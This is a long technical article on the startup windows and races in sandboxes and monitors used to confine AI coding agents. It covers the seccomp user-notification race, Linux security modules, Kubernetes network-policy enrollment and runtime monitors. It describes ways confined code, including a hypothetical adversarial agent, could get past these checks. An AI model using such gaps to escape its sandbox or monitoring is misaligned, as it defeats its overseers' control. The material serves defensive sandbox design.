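A program can remove the surplus by installing a second filter once it has started. This works well for software whose developers planned for it. The first filter has to allow the program to install more filters, and the program can still use the calls in S \ R until the second one takes effect, so the stricter rule has a startup window. Whoever writes untrusted code has no reason to make it install the second filter.

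S adds little to R for a coding agent's build and test commands, because they open files and start programs throughout their run. The surplus matters more for a narrow tool such as a file converter. Runc has a similar difficulty when no_new_privs is off, because the filter it installs early must then allow the calls it uses to drop its privileges.

### Passing a call to a supervisor

Linux 5.0 added user notification, which lets a filter refer a system call to another process, called the supervisor. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the procedure. The thread to be confined, called the target, installs a filter with a special flag, and the kernel returns a file descriptor for receiving notifications. The supervisor then obtains a copy of that descriptor.

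When the target makes a call that the filter refers to the supervisor, the kernel pauses the target before running the call. It sends the supervisor the call's number and raw arguments, the target's thread ID and a unique number for the request. Unlike the filter, the supervisor can then read the target's memory to find out which file the target is trying to open.

The supervisor can reply with a result, either success or an error, which the kernel returns to the target without running the call. Since Linux 5.5, it can instead tell the kernel to run the call as usual.

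A late supervisor does not create a startup window. Referred calls wait for an answer as long as some process holds the descriptor, and fail with an error if none does, perhaps because the supervisor has crashed. If the target itself sends the descriptor to the supervisor, the filter is already active, so it must let that message through without referring it. Otherwise the target would wait for an answer from a supervisor that does not yet have the descriptor. The supervisor can instead fetch the descriptor from the target, which avoids the extra permission.

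### The race when a call continues

The same manual page says the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy!" Jann Horn of Google reported the problem behind this warning, and Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk, in *seccomp_unotify.2*, added what their change note calls "strongly worded text". The problem arises from the order of events when the supervisor lets a call continue:

| Moment | Event | File name in the program's memory |
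|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thread asks to open a file, and the kernel pauses the thread | Permitted |
| 2 | The supervisor copies the name and approves it | Permitted |
| 3 | Another thread changes the name | Forbidden |
| 4 | The supervisor tells the kernel to continue | Forbidden |
| 5 | The kernel reads the name and opens the file | Forbidden |

Moment 3 is possible because the kernel pauses only the thread that made the call, so the program's other threads can keep writing to the memory they share with it.

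The kernel documentation advises supervisors to copy all arguments into their own memory before deciding. The supervisor then bases its decision on one fixed set of values, but this doesn't protect a call that it allows to continue, because the kernel doesn't use the supervisor's copy.

The supervisor can safely rely on raw argument values because the target's saved registers are stable while it waits, according to a code comment in Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v4 3/6] seccomp*. (Wang, a co-author of *Sandlock*, has proposed several changes to user notification.) A supervisor can therefore count the processes a program has created and refuse any more once it reaches its limit. A filter could not do this because it keeps no state between calls.

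According to the manual page, the supervisor may let other calls continue only when the kernel or another security mechanism would stop them if their arguments changed to something unsafe. In the manual's example, a container manager performs the mounts that need its privileges and lets the others continue. If the container changes the arguments of a continued call, the kernel still applies its ordinary permission checks, so the container can't do anything it couldn't have done without a supervisor.

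A supervisor that is the only barrier to a file cannot meet this condition. It may still help against faulty code, which is unlikely to rewrite a file name at exactly the wrong moment, but it gives no guarantee against code that does so on purpose.

This weakness is much older than user notification. Tal Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) covers the practical problems of security tools that intercept system calls. Wang and Zheng credit Garfinkel with cataloguing the classic hazards, including argument races and indirect paths to a forbidden resource. Robert Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) demonstrated working attacks on three such tools, GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG. The tools differed in design, but each checked arguments in memory that the confined program could still change. Anyone who builds an agent sandbox on the "continue" reply today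 is repeating a mistake known since at least 2007.

### Performing the operation for the program

The accepted remedy is for the supervisor to perform the operation itself. It copies the file name once, checks the copy and opens the file from that copy. It then places the resulting file descriptor in the target, which Linux has allowed since version 5.9, and reports success. The kernel never runs the target's original call, so a later change to the target's memory has no effect. This fits the manual page's stated purpose for user notification, which is to perform calls on the target's behalf. Sandlock uses the same method for network connections that need a decision at run time.

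The supervisor still has to avoid some races. Its notification identifies the target by thread ID, which Linux may give to an unrelated process if the target exits. The supervisor could then read the wrong process's memory. A signal can also interrupt the target's call. The target may then reuse the memory that held the file name, and the supervisor would act on whatever bytes it found there.

The Linux man-pages therefore require the supervisor to check with the kernel after each read, before using the data, that the request is still valid. They also warn that a supervisor can never safely write to the target's memory. Since Linux 5.14, the supervisor can add a file descriptor to the target and reply in a single step, so an interruption cannot leave a stray descriptor there.

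Copying the name also does not prevent the link races that affected runc. The supervisor may have more access than the program it serves, so it too has to check what it opened before handing over the descriptor.

A supervisor cannot use this method for exec, because exec replaces the process that calls it, so the supervisor would replace itself. To check a command's arguments, the supervisor has to let the original call continue and make sure that nothing can change the arguments in memory before the kernel reads them. One way is to stop every process and thread that shares the memory, and to refuse the call if any of them can't be stopped.

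### Kernel changes in 2025 and 2026

The seccomp changes that kernel developers have accepted since 2025 make user notification more reliable but do not close the race. One of them concerns signals. If a signal interrupts the target while the supervisor is doing a slow job such as a mount, the supervisor may finish the job after the target has given up on it. A filter option prevents this by making the target ignore non-fatal signals once the supervisor has received the request. Nixdorf (2025) found that the option failed if the signal arrived after the supervisor had replied, so the target could see an interrupted call although the supervisor had done the work. Cook (2025), in *[GIT PULL] seccomp updates for v6.18-rc1*, submitted the fix for Linux 6.18. According to Cook (2026), in *[GIT PULL] seccomp update for v7.1-rc1*, the update for Linux 7.1 changed only a test.

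The kernel documentation now also describes an option for signals that arrive before the supervisor has received the request. The kernel lets the program handle the signal and then restarts the call. The program may have changed its arguments while handling the signal, so the supervisor has to treat the restarted call as a new request. According to the documentation, the option does not prevent check-use races. Repeated signals can also delay a request indefinitely.

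Notification filters also cannot be nested, because a process can have only one, including any it inherits. Mikhalitsyn (2025) gave the example of a container inside another container, where the two runtimes need to supervise different calls. Runtimes often turn off their own notifications when they detect that they are already confined. An agent sandbox that depends on a supervisor would have the same problem inside a container that already uses one. Mikhalitsyn, in *[PATCH v3 6/7] seccomp*, proposed a kernel change that would allow nesting, but only if every outer notification filter had opted in.

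Wang has tried to close the "continue" race, giving AI agents as the reason. Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp*, describes an adversarial agent that starts a second thread to change an argument after the supervisor has inspected it. The next version, *[RFC PATCH v2 0/3] seccomp*, again names adversarial agents as the threat. Neither version cites a case of an agent doing this, so they show only what a sandbox developer thinks it necessary to guard against.

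Wang abandoned two designs. The first would have made the kernel copy the arguments when the supervisor inspected them and use that copy when the call resumed. It required changes wherever the kernel reads such arguments, and it covered only the most common kinds of argument. The second kept its code within seccomp by reimplementing selected system calls there.

In the current design, posted on 24 July (Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v7 0/8] seccomp*), the supervisor writes the approved argument into a block of memory and seals it against changes. The kernel makes this block visible in the target's memory, where the target cannot alter or remove it. The supervisor then resumes the call with the argument pointing to the sealed block. The kernel also checks the changed call against any outer filters, so a supervisor cannot use the mechanism to make a call they forbid. This check avoids the mistake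 Linux made with tracers before version 4.8.

The design would work for exec, which the act-on-behalf method cannot handle, but not for clone3, because the proposal does not redirect any call that creates a process. Wang also excludes some calls that behave in complicated ways when a signal interrupts them.

In June 2026, Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, told Wang that he preferred not to make user notification a security boundary because it has "so many corner cases". Wang replied that Sandlock would be the first user of the feature, and that its current workaround for the race, tracing the confined program, was ugly and slow.

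In November 2026, the kernel documentation still did not describe Wang's design. Without that design, a supervisor enforcing a rule about a file name or a command must perform the operation itself, stop everything that could change the arguments, or refuse the call.

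## Linux security modules and the moment a rule attaches

A supervisor outside the kernel has to predict which file the kernel will open. A Linux security module avoids most races over file names because it checks access inside the kernel, after the kernel has found the file. The result of that check also depends on which rules apply to the requesting process. SELinux and AppArmor usually determine those rules at exec, Landlock when a process restricts itself, and BPF LSM when an operator attaches a program.

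### Why a hook avoids most races

When a program asks to open a file, the kernel copies the name from the program's memory and follows it, through any links, to an internal object that represents the file. It then makes its ordinary permission checks and calls the security module hook with that object. If no module refuses, the kernel opens the same object. Another thread can still change the name in memory or replace a directory with a link, but by then the kernel is no longer using the name.

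The developers of the LSM framework put its hooks just ahead of each access, where the kernel has already translated names and handles into its own objects. *LSM Design* (Wright, 2002) explains why the developers chose this over intercepting system calls. A loadable module could intercept calls without any change to the kernel, but interception is not race-free, can duplicate work that the kernel does anyway, and may lack information that a policy needs.

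Most Linux security module hooks can only deny access. The kernel runs its ordinary checks first and doesn't call the module if they fail, so a badly written policy generally can't give a program more access than it would have without the module.

The hook's decision also depends on which process is making the request. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the framework adds security fields to the kernel's records of processes, files, sockets and other objects, and some hooks exist only to manage these fields. A module such as SELinux stores a process's label there. The access hook runs for every process from the start, but it applies the wrong rules if the label is missing or out of date. When SELinux or AppArmor restricts a process late, it is usually because the label was set late.

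Moving a file can also change which rule applies to it, because AppArmor's file rules name paths and Landlock's cover a directory and everything beneath it. Landlock therefore stops a confined program from moving files between directories unless its policy allows this, and even then it blocks any move that would give the program new access to the file. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, documents a flaw in this protection that has since been fixed. After someone moved a directory out of a bind mount (a second view of a directory tree), a confined program could widen its access by renaming or linking files.

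Many checks happen only once, when a program opens a file. The kernel has a separate hook for later reads and writes, and SELinux uses it to repeat the check if the labels or policy have changed since the program opened the file. No hook runs when a program reads a file it has already mapped into memory, because that takes no system call.

The kernel fixes its list of active modules at boot, so an operator can't add SELinux or Landlock to a machine that started without it. In *BPFCONTAIN*, Findlay, Barrera and Somayaji (2021) said they knew of no container runtime that would refuse to run without such a module, and they described this as effectively failing open.

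### SELinux

SELinux gives every process and file a label, and its policy lists what processes with one label may do to objects with another. The kernel starts before it has a policy, and SELinux enforces nothing until init, the first ordinary process, loads one. Red Hat's *The Role of Policy in the Boot Process*, written for an older release, gives roughly this order:

1. The kernel assigns the initial process a placeholder label called kernel.
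2. Init checks that SELinux is present and switched on, and finds the configured policy.
3. Init loads the policy, and the kernel maps the placeholder to a real label.
4. Init executes itself again so that the policy can move it to a label of its own.
5. Init starts the rest of the system.

This arrangement began with a wrapper, described in *SE Linux Policy Loading* (2008), that loaded the policy before starting the real init, to show that an ordinary program could do the job. Patching init itself was then easy, because init could already re-execute itself for upgrades and changing its label took little extra work.

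Exec is a sensible moment to change a label because it discards the old program's memory, so the new label applies to a known program from its first instruction. The Fedora Project Wiki traces the labels from the kernel to init, a startup script and then a web server. At each step, a policy rule determines the new label from the current process's label and the program file's label.

Without a matching rule, the new program keeps the label of the process that started it. This inheritance matters more for agents than the boot sequence does, because a model's commands normally run long after init has loaded the policy. In the release that Red Hat describes, even init stayed unconfined because the default policy had no transition for it. Current Fedora and Red Hat systems confine many services but still leave ordinary users' programs unconfined by default. A coding agent that a user starts from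 a shell, and the commands it runs, therefore stay unconfined for as long as they run, unless someone has written a policy for them.

A process that started before the policy loaded and never re-executes keeps the kernel's label. Mosnacek (2023), in *[v3] selinux* points out that the kernel needs wide permissions, so a process left over from early boot has them too. If the policy's author tightens the kernel's permissions, a leftover process with a legitimate job may stop working. The process can get a better label by re-executing or requesting a change itself, but both depend on its cooperation.

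Mosnacek's patch gives a separate label to every program that starts through exec before the policy loads. Nothing enforces this label until the policy loads, so the patch doesn't shorten the window. But once the policy is in force, it can restrict the processes that started earlier without also restricting the kernel. Developers had reverted an earlier version because it broke software on machines where no policy was loaded yet, and they accepted the revised one in November 2023. The change takes effect only if the policy enables it, so a machine with a new kernel and an old policy behaves as before.

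Policy changes reach running processes quickly because SELinux stores a label on each process and consults the current rules when it checks an operation. If an administrator removes a permission from the web server's label, the running server loses it at the next check. If the administrator writes a new label for a program already running, the program normally has to restart to receive it.

Seccomp and Landlock can interfere with these label changes because an unprivileged process has to set no_new_privs before using either, and that setting also limits label changes at exec. If the policy does not allow a change under no_new_privs, an automatic change fails silently and the program starts with the launcher's label. If the launcher has requested a specific label, exec fails instead. Requesting the label explicitly is therefore safer for a sandbox that combines these mechanisms.

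### AppArmor

An AppArmor profile lists what a program may do, mostly by path, without needing a label on every file. The kernel normally selects a profile at exec by matching the program's path. A container runtime instead requests a profile by name for the next exec, the step that failed in the runc label flaws.

What happens to running programs depends on whether they already have a profile:

- Loading a new profile does not confine a program that is already running without one. The profile applies the next time the program starts.
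- Replacing a profile changes the rules immediately for processes already running under it.
- Removing a profile leaves its processes unconfined, and loading it again does not confine them again.

Suppose an agent starts at 9:00 without a profile, an administrator loads one for it at 9:10, and the agent restarts at 17:00. The agent runs unconfined for eight hours, even though the profile is loaded after ten minutes. If the agent had instead started with a faulty profile and the administrator had replaced it at 9:10, the fault would have lasted ten minutes.

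A service manager usually restarts a service by stopping it and starting it again. If stopping AppArmor unloaded its profiles, a restart would leave every running program unconfined, even after the profiles were reloaded. AppArmor's service file for systemd, the usual service manager on Linux, therefore does nothing on stop. The aa-status tool lists running programs that have a profile but are not confined by it, so an operator can find and restart them.

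A child process inherits its parent's profile at fork. At exec, the rules in that profile determine whether the new program keeps the profile, moves to another one or runs unconfined. If an agent's profile lets even one helper program run unconfined, the agent can start an unconfined process for as long as that profile applies.

### Landlock

Landlock lets a process restrict itself without administrator privileges, and it has no system-wide policy. According to the Linux man-pages' *Landlock* (2026), the process uses three system calls to create a ruleset that names the kinds of access to restrict, add rules that allow exceptions for particular directories or network ports, and apply the ruleset. A launcher that does this between fork and exec, as Sandlock does, leaves the new program no startup window for the kinds of access the ruleset covers.

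The restriction survives exec and passes to every thread and process that the restricted thread creates later. A thread can't remove its restriction, but it can add another ruleset as a further layer. Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v1] landlock*, a documentation patch posted in July, explains how the layers combine. The rules in one ruleset come from a single trusted author, so their permissions add up. Separate layers do not have to trust one another, so the kernel allows only what every layer allows. If the rules in layer i permit the sets of actions Rᵢ₁, Rᵢ₂ and so on, the thread may perform

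A = ⋂ᵢ (Rᵢ₁ ∪ Rᵢ₂ ∪ …).

For example, a harness might allow a command to use the project directory and the system's tools. If the command adds a layer that allows the project directory and the user's home directory, it can then use only the project directory. The kernel accepts at most 16 layers. Trying to add a seventeenth returns an error, and a program that ignores the error keeps running under only the first 16.

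Landlock does not restrict files and directories that a process opened before applying the ruleset. Salaün's threat model treats this as intended behavior, because a program can open the files it needs before giving up the ability to open others, and can also receive selected files from a trusted helper. The same applies to io_uring, an interface through which programs queue operations for the kernel. A queue that a process sets up after restricting itself carries the restriction, but Landlock does not revoke access already tied to an older queue. As with seccomp, a launcher for untrusted code therefore has to close unneeded descriptors before running that code.

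Landlock also sets the rights to truncate a file or send commands to a device when a process opens it. A process that opens the same file before and after a restriction can therefore hold two descriptors with different rights. The standard input and output streams are usually opened before the restriction, so it doesn't limit the device commands that a program sends through them. On older systems, a program could use a terminal to gain some control over other programs on the same terminal, so Salaün advises closing or reopening inherited terminal descriptors on those systems.

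Like a seccomp filter installed without TSYNC, Landlock originally left a process's other existing threads unrestricted. Salaün submitted a change adding a flag that lets one call restrict the whole process (Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1*). The Linux man-pages list the new flag under Linux 7.0. In March, shortly before that release, a later pull request fixed problems with interrupts and with threads that exited unexpectedly (Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock fix for v7.0-rc6*).

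A single Landlock call can now restrict every thread in a process, but only if the program sets the flag. The flag overwrites the other threads' Landlock restrictions, so a thread that had restricted itself more tightly can end up with looser rules. Seccomp's TSYNC instead fails if another thread has added a filter of its own. Salaün does not regard the overwriting as weakening a security boundary, because threads that share memory can't be protected from one another anyway.

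The example code in the kernel documentation drops the flag on kernels too old to support it, and a comment warns that the call then restricts only the calling thread. An agent runtime that uses this code after starting background threads confines the whole process on Linux 7.0. On an older kernel, the call still succeeds but leaves the background threads unrestricted. A runtime that has to support older kernels can avoid the problem by restricting itself before it creates any threads.

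The same example lets the program continue if the kernel doesn't support Landlock at all. Salaün recommends this best-effort approach because developers often don't know which kernel their users have, and some protection is better than none. That is reasonable for a document viewer that uses Landlock to limit the damage from its own bugs. A harness about to run untrusted code should probably refuse to continue, as Sandlock does.

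Kernel age also affects which actions Landlock can restrict. Landlock appeared in Linux 5.13, but it could not restrict TCP connections until 6.7. It could not restrict connections to named Unix sockets, which many local services use to receive requests, until 7.1. It still can't restrict changes to a file's permissions or ownership. On an affected kernel, these gaps last for as long as the agent runs.

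### BPF LSM

BPF LSM lets eBPF programs run at the same hooks and refuse operations. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) contrasts these programs with eBPF programs on tracepoints, which run after an event and can only report it.

Once an operator attaches an eBPF program to a hook, the kernel calls it whenever any process reaches that hook, including processes that were already running and have not called exec since. For a rule that depends only on the current operation, such as a ban on opening a particular file, the window ends for all processes when the operator attaches the program.

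A rule on opening files applies only to opens that happen after the rule attaches, so a process that opened the forbidden file earlier can keep reading it through the old descriptor. A second program on the hook for reads and writes could block those reads, but not reads from parts of the file the process had already mapped into memory.

Rules that depend on a process's history are harder to apply to a process that is already running. Suppose a policy forbids any process that has read customer records from connecting to the network. One eBPF program records each read in a shared table, and another checks the table when a process tries to connect. The table is empty when the monitor starts, so a missing entry for an older process could mean either that it never read the records or that it read them before monitoring began. BPFence, Galletta's framework for such policies, assumes that its monitors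 are in place before the process starts, and the operator is responsible for ensuring this.

A monitor may also be unable to determine which policy should apply to a running process. BPFContain, built by Findlay and colleagues, assigns the policy at launch. A user starts a program through a small wrapper, which ties itself to a policy and then executes the program. The program and its children share an ID that eBPF programs use to look up the policy. A process started without the wrapper has no such ID, and assigning one later would leave an enrollment window.

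An operator can recover some of the missing information by using eBPF to list the running processes and their open files. It is best to attach the monitor before making the list, because otherwise a process that starts and opens a file between the two steps escapes both. Even a complete list shows only the files open when it is made, so a process that read the customer records and closed the file looks the same as one that never opened it.

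A policy that needs several eBPF programs on different hooks is fully in force only after the operator has attached the last one. By default, the kernel detaches a program when the process that loaded it exits, unless another process holds a reference or the loader has pinned the attachment in a special file system. If a monitoring service crashes and neither exception applies, its rules disappear and the processes they restricted keep running without them.

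### Proposals for loading policy more directly

SELinux and AppArmor normally receive their policies through files in special kernel file systems. Bélair (2025), in *[PATCH v6 0/5] lsm*, proposed two system calls to supplement those files. One loads a policy for the whole system, and the other lets a process apply a policy to itself. The calls would work in containers where the special file systems are unavailable, avoid partly loaded policies, and shorten boot time on machines with many policies.

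The self-policy call matters more for startup windows because it would let a process add an AppArmor profile on top of its existing restrictions, much as it can add a Landlock layer. The SELinux part of the proposal supports only the system-wide call, so SELinux would still depend mainly on exec to change labels.

SELinux developers raised objections on the day Bélair posted this version. Smalley (2025), in *[PATCH v6 4/5] SELinux* noted that the proposal required a capability that SELinux does not currently require for loading policy, because SELinux makes its own permission checks. Smalley also thought the call would not work with SELinux namespaces, a feature under development that would let a container load its own policy. As Smalley understood the code, a call from inside a namespace would always load the initial namespace's policy. Moore (2025), in *[PATCH v6 4/5] SELinux* quotes this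 objection.

Since version 6.8, Linux has had a narrower system call that lets a process set the label for its next exec without writing to a procfs file. Runc's label flaws misdirected such writes. None of this work lets an administrator put an AppArmor profile on a program that is already running unconfined. Faster loading would shorten a launcher's wait for the policy, but the launcher would still have to wait before calling exec.

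### The four modules compared

The remedies below work best before untrusted code starts.

| Module | What triggers attachment | What remains uncovered | Documented remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux | Init loads the policy at boot; labels then change mainly at exec | Processes left over from early boot keep an early label; programs without a transition rule keep their launcher's label | Re-execute early processes or give them a separate label; write a transition rule or request a label explicitly |
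| AppArmor | A program starts and matches a loaded profile, or its launcher requests one | Programs already running without a profile | Load the profile first, or restart the program afterwards |
| Landlock | A process applies a ruleset to itself | Files opened earlier; other existing threads, unless the program sets the all-threads flag | Close unneeded descriptors first; use the flag on Linux 7.0 or later, or restrict the process before it creates threads |
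| BPF LSM | An operator attaches an eBPF program to a hook | Earlier events, including files already opened; processes not yet tied to a policy | Attach the monitor before the workload starts; launch programs through a wrapper that assigns the policy |

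## Monitors and network rules that arrive after the workload

On a single machine, a launcher can finish restricting a program before calling exec. In a cluster, separate programs on different machines choose where a container will run, start it, and install its network rules. If the program that starts the container doesn't wait for the network rules, the container runs without them until they are installed. An agent service that creates a new container for every task repeats this sequence, and any window in it, each time.

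Security monitors can also start late, because an operator may install, restart or update one while containers are running. Until a late network rule takes effect, the workload runs without that limit. A late monitor that only records activity leaves a gap in the history, which the operator may not notice.

### How a container joins a policy

Kubernetes groups containers into pods, which share one network address, and runs them on machines called nodes. Each pod can carry labels, such as a role or a customer name, and a network policy covers the pods whose labels match it. A new pod goes through roughly these steps:

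1. Someone requests the pod from the API server, which holds the cluster's central records, and the scheduler picks a node for it.
2. On that node, a program called the kubelet has the container runtime prepare the pod, and a network plugin gives it an interface and an address.
3. The runtime starts the pod's containers.
4. The plugin's policy daemon, a background program on the node, receives notice of the pod from the runtime or the API server.
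5. The daemon looks up the pod's labels and works out which policies match.
6. The daemon turns those policies into kernel rules, often eBPF programs with tables of allowed connections, and installs them for the pod.

Some plugins complete steps 4 to 6 before they let step 3 begin. Others run them in parallel with step 3, so containers may already be running during any of those steps. In that case, the enrollment window lasts from the start of the first container to the end of step 6.

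The lookup in step 5 can depend on other machines. Cilium's *Terminology* explains that Cilium, a network plugin built on eBPF, gives the same identity to all pods with the same security-relevant labels. The nodes keep these identities consistent through a shared database. According to Cilium's *Endpoint Lifecycle*, a pod waits for its identity and then for its network rules before Cilium marks it ready. A running pod goes through some of these states again whenever its labels or policies change, so enrollment can happen more than once.

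When Cilium can't find a pod's labels, for instance because the API server is down, it gives the pod a temporary identity called init. In the default enforcement mode, Cilium allows all traffic to and from such a pod unless the operator has written a rule for the init identity. A single rule for incoming or outgoing traffic makes Cilium drop everything else in that direction. The default therefore fails open, and the operator has to know about a rather obscure identity to change that.

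### What Kubernetes specifies

Kubernetes defines the format of network policies but leaves enforcement to the network plugin. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* warns that creating a policy has no effect if the cluster's plugin doesn't support them. The API server still accepts the policy, so the operator sees it listed even though it doesn't restrict any pod, at startup or later.

A pod that no policy covers may connect to anything. Suppose n policies cover a pod's outgoing traffic, and policy i allows the set of connections Rᵢ. Leaving aside what the destination accepts, the pod may make the connections

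A = everything, if n = 0;
A = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ, if n ≥ 1.

The first policy to arrive restricts the pod, and later ones can only give it more access, whereas each added Landlock layer or seccomp filter can only reduce access.

Under the specification, a pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected until the plugin has done so. After that, the plugin must isolate every new pod that the policy covers before the pod starts. Filtering has to work "from the very first instant that any container in that Pod is started". This includes init containers, which do setup work before the main program runs.

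The plugin may install the isolation before the allowed connections, so in the worst case a new pod starts with no network access. This order fails closed, and Kubernetes tells developers to write programs that can cope with it.

The API gives no way to tell when the plugin has processed a policy, and the specification sets no maximum delay. A service that creates a policy and a pod together for each task therefore can't guarantee that the pod will start isolated. It is safer to create, well in advance, a policy that covers every pod in the namespace (a named division of the cluster) and allows no traffic. Per-task policies then only add access, so a late one briefly leaves the task with too little access rather than too much.

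These rules don't cover some traffic, even if they are in place before the workload starts. A pod can always exchange traffic with its own node. Kubernetes doesn't define how network policies apply to pods that use the node's network directly instead of having their own address, and most plugins ignore these pods when matching labels. Whether a new policy cuts connections that are already open also depends on the plugin.

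### Amazon's standard and strict modes

Amazon's network plugin for its managed Kubernetes service has two modes. In standard mode, according to AWS's *Restrict Pod network traffic with Kubernetes network policies*, the plugin configures policies while the pod is being set up, and the pod can send and receive any traffic until the policies are in place. In strict mode, pods start with all traffic denied unless they use the node's network directly. Standard mode is the default, according to AWS re:Post, Amazon's support site.

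AWS doesn't say how long the open period lasts. The best available figures come from a GitHub discussion, *Network Policy Not Enforced on Initial Creation* (kervrosales, 2024). A developer of the plugin, achevuru, explained there that the policy work can't begin until the pod has an address and a working interface. A developer's estimate in the discussion is that the open period usually lasts one to three seconds, depending on the load. Nobody in the thread published a distribution of measured times.

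Another user, samox73, objected that standard mode departs from the Kubernetes specification. That seems right, because for a policy the plugin has already processed, Kubernetes requires isolation before the pod starts, and standard mode doesn't provide it.

A program can do a lot in two seconds, and the total unfiltered time grows with the number of pods started. A service that restarts once a month has two unfiltered seconds a month, while a platform that runs 5,000 short tasks a day, each in its own pod, has 10,000 unfiltered pod-seconds, or about 2.8 hours, every day.

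The developer pointed out that the plugin terminates unauthorized connections once the policy takes effect. A user called jan-g replied that this doesn't help if a program has already sent out cloud credentials. The objection applies to any secret the pod can reach at startup, since closing a connection doesn't retrieve data already sent.

An optional setting gives the policy controller the pod's address sooner. The developer expected it to bring the delay below a second in most cases. But one user found that it saved perhaps a second, and that very small containers still took seven to nine seconds to become reachable in strict mode.

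### Why operators avoid strict mode

Strict mode closes the window but has drawbacks. Some common cluster services try to reach another service only once, at startup, and exit if they fail, so a few seconds without a network may stop them. Every pod also needs a policy that allows its legitimate traffic, including name lookups.

pelzerim (2024), in *Determine if network policies are applied*, described a workload close to that of an agent service, with one pod per run and pods constantly coming and going. In standard mode, policies sometimes took effect only after the work had begun, and the plugin then cut off legitimate requests. Strict mode failed to set up policies for 25% of pods after a while. The user tried adding an init container that watched the plugin's log for a message that the policy was attached, but even that wasn't reliable. This is one user's report on a 2024 version, so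 the 25% says little about other clusters. It does explain why somebody might choose the mode with the window.

A developer in the thread that kervrosales started suggested saving work in strict mode with one allow-all policy per namespace, for pods that have no policy of their own. Because policies are additive, an allow-all policy that covers every pod in a namespace cancels any narrower policy there. According to Kubernetes, no other policy can then deny those pods a connection. An operator who follows the suggestion has to keep confined agents in a different namespace or write the allow-all policy so that it doesn't match them.

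Strict mode also had a bug in how it handled policy deletion. According to AWS re:Post's *AWS VPC CNI*, when an operator deleted a pod's policies, the pod went back to allowing all traffic instead of denying it. Version 1.19.3 of the plugin fixed this. On earlier versions, an operator who updated a policy by deleting and recreating it would have left the pod open to all traffic in between, even if the pod had started safely.

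Amazon's plugin never applies network policies to some pods. AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* says that policies apply only to pods that belong to a Deployment, an object that keeps a chosen number of identical pods running. A standalone pod without a recorded owner can't have a network policy. A platform that creates a standalone pod for each agent task could easily leave those pods unfiltered. The plugin also filters only a pod's primary network interface, so policies don't affect traffic through additional interfaces.

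Calico, another network plugin, has an optional setting that delays a pod's containers until their policy is in place or a set time has passed. Tigera's *Configure the Calico CNI plugins* gives an example in which a pod waits up to ten seconds and then starts regardless. Tigera presents the setting as a way to avoid startup errors. Anyone relying on it for security would also need to know how Calico treats traffic from a pod that starts before its rules are in place.

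### Nodes that accept pods too early

The network plugin is a program that has to start on each node, usually in its own pod. Kubernetes' *CNI Readiness* describes a resulting race in which a new node reports that it is ready and the scheduler sends it pods while the plugin may still be initializing. Gardener's *Readiness of Shoot Worker Nodes* notes that the kubelet doesn't take essential pods like the plugin's into account when it reports readiness.

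If the node has no working network plugin, a new pod can't get an address and normally has to wait. The risk is greater where a cloud provider has preinstalled a different plugin. According to Cilium's *Considerations on Node Pool Taints and Unmanaged Pods*, a pod that starts before Cilium may get its address from the other plugin and remain unmanaged. Cilium then doesn't apply its policies to the pod's own interface, even after it is running.

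Operators can reduce the risk with a taint, a mark on a node that keeps pods away until Cilium removes it. One kind of taint only stops the scheduler from assigning new pods. After a reboot, pods already assigned to the node can start alongside Cilium and end up unmanaged. A stronger kind also keeps those pods from running. Cilium recommends the stronger kind, but warns that if the cloud provider puts the taint back at the wrong moment, Kubernetes will evict pods that were working properly. (Kubernetes' *Introducing Node Readiness Controller* (2026) presents a tool that manages taints like these automatically.)

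### Starting, restarting and reloading a monitor

Runtime security tools monitor what processes do on a node. Falco records suspicious events and raises alerts. Tetragon also records events, and it can block an operation or kill the process. KubeArmor blocks operations through the kernel's security modules.

When Falco starts, it builds a list of the running processes from procfs and then applies its rules to new events, so it can't report what those processes did before it started. While Falco is stopped, the containers keep running and Falco records nothing.

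A Tetragon rule that covers every process on the machine applies to running processes as soon as its eBPF programs attach. A rule for particular pods can't apply until Tetragon has information about those pods. If Tetragon waits for the API server to supply it, the container may already be running by the time it arrives. Tetragon's optional container runtime hook supplies the information before the container starts.

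Stopping Tetragon normally removes its rules. A configuration option instead leaves its eBPF programs in the kernel, so the old rules stay in force until Tetragon restarts and loads its rules again. Containers that the rules already cover stay covered throughout. But a pod that starts in the meantime may not be covered by a pod-specific rule, because no Tetragon process is running to enroll it.

KubeArmor can apply a new rule to a running container when it uses BPF LSM. When it uses AppArmor, it can do so only if the container already has a profile.

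A reload is safest if the tool switches from the old rules to the new ones in a single step, or loads the new ones before removing the old. If it removes the old rules first, even a container that has been covered for months briefly loses that coverage. Published timings for these gaps are hard to find, so an operator who needs one has to measure it on their own machines.

### Hooks that fail silently

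A monitor can also be running and still miss events. *Hardening eBPF for runtime security*, by Guillaume Fournier of the monitoring company Datadog, describes five years of such problems. Datadog's Workload Protection uses eBPF on thousands of different systems. An eBPF program that attaches on a developer's machine may fail to attach on a customer's, because the kernel there has renamed the function it hooks or the compiler has merged that function into another.

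Datadog defines a minimum set of eBPF programs that must load and attach. If any of them fails, the monitor reports why and does not start. It also tests itself at startup and sends the results to Datadog. Stopping with an error is much better than failing silently, but the workload keeps running without the monitor, so the machine as a whole still fails open unless something else holds the workload back.

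A monitor can also lose hooks that it has already attached. If an update unloads and reloads a kernel module, any hooks on that module's functions are lost, and the monitor gets no events from them. Datadog now watches for reloaded modules and reattaches its hooks, so it misses these events only until reattachment. Fournier doesn't say how long this takes.

Some hooks run when a kernel function returns, and the kernel limits how many of these can be active at once. Under heavy load, it silently skips any beyond that limit. Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* describes the default limit as hard-coded at 4,096 as of Linux 6.4.5. Datadog raises the limit for its own hooks as far as it safely can, and uses them only to add detail to events it has already caught elsewhere.

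Events can also get lost on the way to the monitor. An eBPF observation program can't slow down the process it watches, so a burst of activity may overflow the buffer. Trail of Bits says that starting a container can cause a surprisingly large burst. A recording tool may therefore be least reliable in the first moments of a new workload, even if the tool was running long before.

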